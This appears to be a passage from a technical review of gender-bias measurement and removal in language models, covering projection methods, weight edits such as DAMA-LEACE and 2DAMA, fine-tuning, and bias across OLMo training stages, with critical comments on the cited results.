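Object nouns help because they have a grammatical gender but, ideally, no social one. The difference between feminine and masculine object nouns gives a grammatical direction, here (1, 0). Removing it from g leaves a purely social direction, and projecting out that direction doesn't change "mesa". Zhou and colleagues separated the two directions in static embeddings in 2019, and Xiao and Li estimate the grammatical direction in contextual embeddings.

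They collected almost 6,000 object nouns in Spanish and as many in French. To test a direction, they project it out and compare the gap between masculine and feminine words before and after:

noun reduction = 1 − (gap after / gap before)

occupation preservation = gap after / gap before

The first score uses object nouns. The second uses 100 pairs of job titles, such as "actor" and "actriz", whose gender difference the method should preserve. The ideal value for both is 1, and a method that changed nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

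| Estimator | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

Linear discriminant analysis preserves the most because it removes the least gender. BETO, a BERT model trained only on Spanish, scored 0.98 and 0.92 with the difference of means and fixed templates. Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, removed about as much gender from Spanish nouns but preserved only 0.78 and 0.83 of the gap between job titles.

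Object nouns aren't perfectly neutral. For example, Spanish literature often gives feminine traits to the moon ("luna", a feminine noun). Xiao and Li therefore tried giving less weight to nouns with strong social associations, but in BETO this lowered noun reduction to about 0.92 and hardly changed preservation. They conclude that unweighted templates give the best directions. Templates removed the most grammatical gender, but Wikipedia sentences had the better combined score in three of the six combinations of language and model because they preserved more of the difference between job titles.

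The paper also defines its scores unclearly. Its formulas measure the gap along the direction just removed, where every word scores zero, so noun reduction would always be 1 and preservation always 0. Another passage mentions a separate social direction, which would explain the reported values. In either case, the scores don't measure whether stereotypes about nurses or engineers became weaker, and removing grammatical gender is only the first step towards weakening them.

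### A Dutch BERT that misses the subject's gender

The solution for Spanish doesn't work in Dutch, because Dutch object nouns have no systematic masculine or feminine marking. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove suggest using invented job titles instead, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which can't have acquired stereotypes. They also left "zij" and "haar" out of their list of attribute words, because "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair".

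Researchers trained a BERT from scratch on 26 million words of Dutch books and used an SVM to find the gender direction in its final layer. They then projected job titles from sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") onto that direction. The job title fell on the side of the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fit a stereotype and 43.7% of those that contradict one.

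Rearranging their results shows how little the subject matters. The table gives the share of titles on the feminine side. Feminine titles have an ending like the "-ster" in "verpleegster" (female nurse), while unmarked titles can refer to anyone.

| Profession and title | Man as subject | Woman as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men, unmarked | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly women, unmarked | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly men, feminine | | 83% |
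| Mostly women, feminine | | 97% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman has almost no effect on the embedding of an unmarked job title, but a feminine ending on the title has a large effect. This weakens the usual worry that debiasing removes factual information about gender. If the embedding of "loodgieter" (plumber) takes up almost nothing from "vrouw" (woman), there is little such information to remove. Feminine titles are different, because the ending itself indicates gender.

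The test may miss smaller effects because it only counts shifts that change the sign of the projection. It also leaves out the SVM's constant term, so zero may not be the true dividing line. The training corpus was also far smaller than the original BERT's, and a larger model might make better use of the subject.

### Using English words to debias Chinese

Multilingual models raise the possibility of finding a direction in one language and removing it in another. Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020), tested this with a method called DensRay. With equal numbers of feminine and masculine examples, it looks for the unit vector q that maximises

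the sum of (q·(v − w))² over pairs of different gender − the sum of (q·(v − w))² over pairs of the same gender

Suppose the feminine embeddings are (1, 3) and (1, −3) and the masculine ones are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). PCA would pick the second axis, where the vectors vary most. DensRay gives the first axis a score of 16 and the second a score of 72 − 72 = 0, so it picks the first, which separates the genders. Like the difference of means, DensRay needs two lists, but their items don't have to be paired.

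Liang and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences containing 46 English family words to compute a gender direction for each layer, then projected it out of that layer. To measure bias, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in templates such as "___ is a professor", dividing the larger by the smaller and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. In the English BERT-base, the average fell from 1.98 to 0.36, which means the typical ratio fell from 7.2 to 1.4.

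They then applied English directions to multilingual BERT and tested it on English templates and their Chinese translations:

| Test language | Bias | Total probability of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.66 → 1.33 | 0.65 → 0.46 |
| Chinese | 1.39 → 1.22 | 0.31 → 0.17 |

The English directions reduced bias in Chinese only slightly, from a typical ratio of 4.0 to 3.4. Transfer between languages can't fully explain this weak result, because the method also worked much less well on English in the multilingual model than in BERT-base. The total probability of the two pronouns nearly halved in Chinese, but hardly changed in the English BERT-base. This suggests that projection damaged the multilingual model's Chinese predictions as well as making them slightly more even.

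### When words see only earlier context

BERT computes the embedding of "nurse" from the words on both sides. A generative model such as Llama computes it only from "nurse" and the words before it. In "The nurse said he was tired", the embedding of "nurse" therefore contains no information from "he", so projecting gender out of it can't remove what "he" contributes. The conflict between stereotype and factual gender remains in "He is a nurse", where "he" comes first.

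In generative models, researchers usually look for gender at the last token of a prompt, the only one whose embedding can draw on the whole text. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) prompted eight models to identify which gender a sentence describes and took the last token's embedding at every layer. To find a gender direction for each layer, they weighted each embedding by the difference between the probabilities of a feminine and a masculine answer and subtracted the average embedding of neutral prompts. They kept the direction from one layer, usually a late one, and projected it out of every token's embedding at that layer.

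The bias score is the typical size of the difference between the two probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.65 to 0.32, while an ordinary difference of means reduced it only to 0.60. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.02. But half the dataset keeps words that state the person's gender, and for those sentences a large difference is correct. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model has lost factual gender information too.

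The direction also needed adjusting for a new task. When Cyberey and colleagues tested Qwen-1.8B on filling in pronouns, most sentences scored as feminine, including many for which the model gave "he" a higher probability. Subtracting the average embedding of the new task's sentences improved the results. Subtracting an average also helps with the component that all of BERT's embeddings share.

Three steps of the per-layer method carry over to generative models: contrasting gendered examples, finding a direction in each layer and projecting it out. Researchers read the embedding at a different position, and one well-chosen layer can be enough. Projection also works inside a layer. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes a four-dimensional bias subspace from the output of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.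 Switching off a whole head would also remove its other functions, such as tracking pronouns.

### Building the projection into the weights

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, make the projection a permanent part of the model. They edit feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They treat such a layer as a matrix S that turns an input u into an output v, and look for a replacement P that minimises

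the average of ‖Pu − v‖², subject to Cov(Pu, z) = 0

where z represents the stereotyped gender of a profession in prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because". The solution is to calculate the LEACE transformation for the layer's output and multiply S by it. This version, DAMA-LEACE, adds no computation when the model runs, and researchers don't need to choose how many dimensions to remove.

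The second version, 2DAMA, tries to preserve factual gender, such as that of "king" and "queen". It also measures how each dimension varies with the gender of such words, and keeps those that vary mostly with factual gender. In each of the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, it kept 12 to 22 dimensions and erased at least 300. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

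To test the models, Limisiewicz and colleagues used professions and other words that human raters had scored from −1 (feminine) to 1 (masculine), once for stereotype and once for factual gender. They fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + b

An aₛ of 0.244 means a fully male stereotype raises the difference by 24.4 percentage points compared with a neutral word. A good method lowers aₛ and keeps a_f high.

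| Model | Version | Stereotype, aₛ | Factual, a_f | a_f / aₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
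| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

2DAMA keeps more factual gender than DAMA-LEACE in every model, but it also keeps more of the stereotype. This trade-off, which we calculated from their results and show in the last column, improves a little in Llama 2 13B, hardly changes in the 7B model and gets clearly worse in Llama 3. A weaker version of DAMA-LEACE might therefore do about as well. 2DAMA is guaranteed to leave factual gender intact when erasing the stereotype only if the two signals lie in orthogonal subspaces and are conditionally independent, meaning that once the embedding is known, neither reveals anything more about the other. Limisiewicz and colleagues consider conditional independence unlikely in practice.

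The stereotype coefficient of Llama 2 13B fell by only half, even though the edit erased nearly all the covariance in 12 layers. The unedited layers and the attention heads can still carry the stereotype to the output. Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three models, a moderate loss.

The researchers also edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2. To translate "the doctor" into German, the model has to choose between the masculine "der Arzt" and the feminine "die Ärztin". The researchers measured the stereotype gap, which is how much better the model does when a person's gender fits the stereotype for the job. An edit based on German prompts reduced this gap from 30.5 to 14.4 points in German and from 26.3 to 15.1 in Czech. An edit based on English, German and Czech prompts reduced it from 10.2 to 1.3 in Russian, even though none of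 the prompts were in Russian.

These results are less impressive because the gap between men and women grew from 2.1 to 21.6 points in Czech with German prompts, and from 25.7 to 33.4 points in Russian with the combined prompts. A model that translated every job title as masculine would have no stereotype gap, so a smaller stereotype gap can reflect a stronger masculine default. In Czech, 2DAMA with a setting that preserves more factual gender limited the gap between men and women to 7.2 points.

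### Projection and training on Llama 3.1

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compares nullspace projection with two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B. The models complete sentences such as "The nurse was", and a completion passes if it contains at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident", and one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on 750 sentences that pass. Direct preference optimisation trains it on 750 pairs, each with a passing sentence marked as better than a failing one.

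| Method | Completions that pass |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.87% |
| Preference optimisation | 4.5% |
| Nullspace projection | 0.09% |

The experiment only weakly supports Mahesh's conclusions that preference learning can't teach a model to combine two requirements and that projection removes legitimate descriptions along with stereotypes. The fine-tuning sentences came from templates filled with the same 20 words the test looks for, so a near-perfect score shows mainly that the model learned to use those words. Preference optimisation ran at a quarter of the learning rate, which may explain part of its failure.

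After projection, 95% of completions contained none of the 20 words. But Mahesh reports no result for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. In the three other models he tested without debiasing, 80% to 87% of completions also contained none of the words, so projection may have removed few words. The test also doesn't compare descriptions of women and men, or of nurses and engineers, so a model could pass every time and still call nurses "caring" more often than engineers.

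### Expressed and encoded bias

Supervised fine-tuning can change what a model writes without removing the associations behind it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B using the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". For expressed bias, they generated 60 continuations for each profession and calculated

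(feminine continuations − masculine continuations) / all continuations

To measure encoded bias, they took the difference of means as the gender direction in each layer and projected the prompt's last token onto it. They then compared the professions' spread along that direction with their spread along random directions.

Fine-tuning on more than 12,000 examples moved Llama's expressed score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17. In a set of 60 continuations, this means masculine ones outnumber feminine ones by about 10 instead of 54. The encoded spread also shrank but stayed above the random range. The order of the professions persisted, and those with the most feminine embeddings after fine-tuning were still largely those whose members the original model had described as women. Some prompts could bring the stereotypes back.

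Bouchouchi and colleagues then projected out the gender direction at every layer and token without changing the original model's weights. A measure of how much expressed bias differs between professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as after fine-tuning. The direction therefore influenced which gender the model produced. But they tested general ability only in the fine-tuned models, and they don't report whether a model still follows a stated pronoun after projection.

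The close match between embeddings and output contrasts with the weak correlations that Kaneko and colleagues found in masked models, and with An and colleagues' results for first names. Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute the match to using the same prompts for both measurements. They also compared professions within one model, whereas Kaneko and colleagues compared 28 models, so the results don't contradict each other.

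Fine-tuning also had a narrower effect than the results on short prompts suggest. It reduced bias from 0.28 to 0.08 in reading exercises for English learners, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. Projection reduced bias in both.

Research on translation has found a similar delay between encoding gender and using it. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 2's attention to gender cues rose most during further training for translation. Its tendency to default to the masculine fell markedly only after it had also learned to follow instructions.

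### Bias across the stages of training

Developers now train generative models in several stages. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) measured bias after each stage of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have released all the intermediate versions. The researchers asked each version for short narratives about people in 15 occupations, without stating a gender in the prompt, then used another model to classify each person's gender in the 9,600 narratives.

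| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 |

Odds are the probability of a woman divided by that of a man. Multiplying them by 3.14 raises a 50% probability to 76%, but a 1% probability only to 3%. Occupation mattered much more than training stage. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The model overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

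The later stages made women more common in the stories but left strong differences between occupations. An average preference for "he" or "she" would not show this, because it can move towards balance while carpenters remain men and secretaries remain women. But the regression assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so the figures above can't show whether the stereotypes became somewhat weaker.

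The cause of the shift towards women is unclear. Feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones in the fine-tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues studied one 7-billion-parameter model in English, so larger models may behave differently.

### What binary word lists leave out

All these methods define gender by contrasting feminine with masculine examples, so they largely leave out non-binary people. Suppose the average embeddings of descriptions of women, men and non-binary people are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting out the difference between women and men moves the first two to (0, 0) but leaves the third at (0, 1). The averages for women and men are now the same, but the average for non-binary people is still different, and any stereotypes about them can remain. Making all three averages equal requires removing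 a second direction, which a list of "he" and "she" words can't supply.

Many bias scores compare only "he" and "she". A model that gives each a probability of 0.49 and singular "they" almost none gets a perfect score on any measure based on the ratio of "he" to "she". Limisiewicz and colleagues' prompts allow "they" as a continuation, but their equation uses only "he" and "she". Gadhia and colleagues used two genders because the US labour statistics do, and they acknowledge that their results don't show how models represent non-binary people or neopronouns such as "xe".

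Adding more words to the lists would help only partly. "They" is usually plural, so its average embedding would mix number with gender, as Dutch "zij" does. Neopronouns are rare, so there would be few sentences to average over. Liang and colleagues propose replacing the two lists with several sets of attributes, and DensRay's formula already allows more than two groups. Cyberey and colleagues add that a single axis can hide bias against people who belong to several groups at once. For example, a model could treat women and men equally on average and still treat women of one ethnicity worse.
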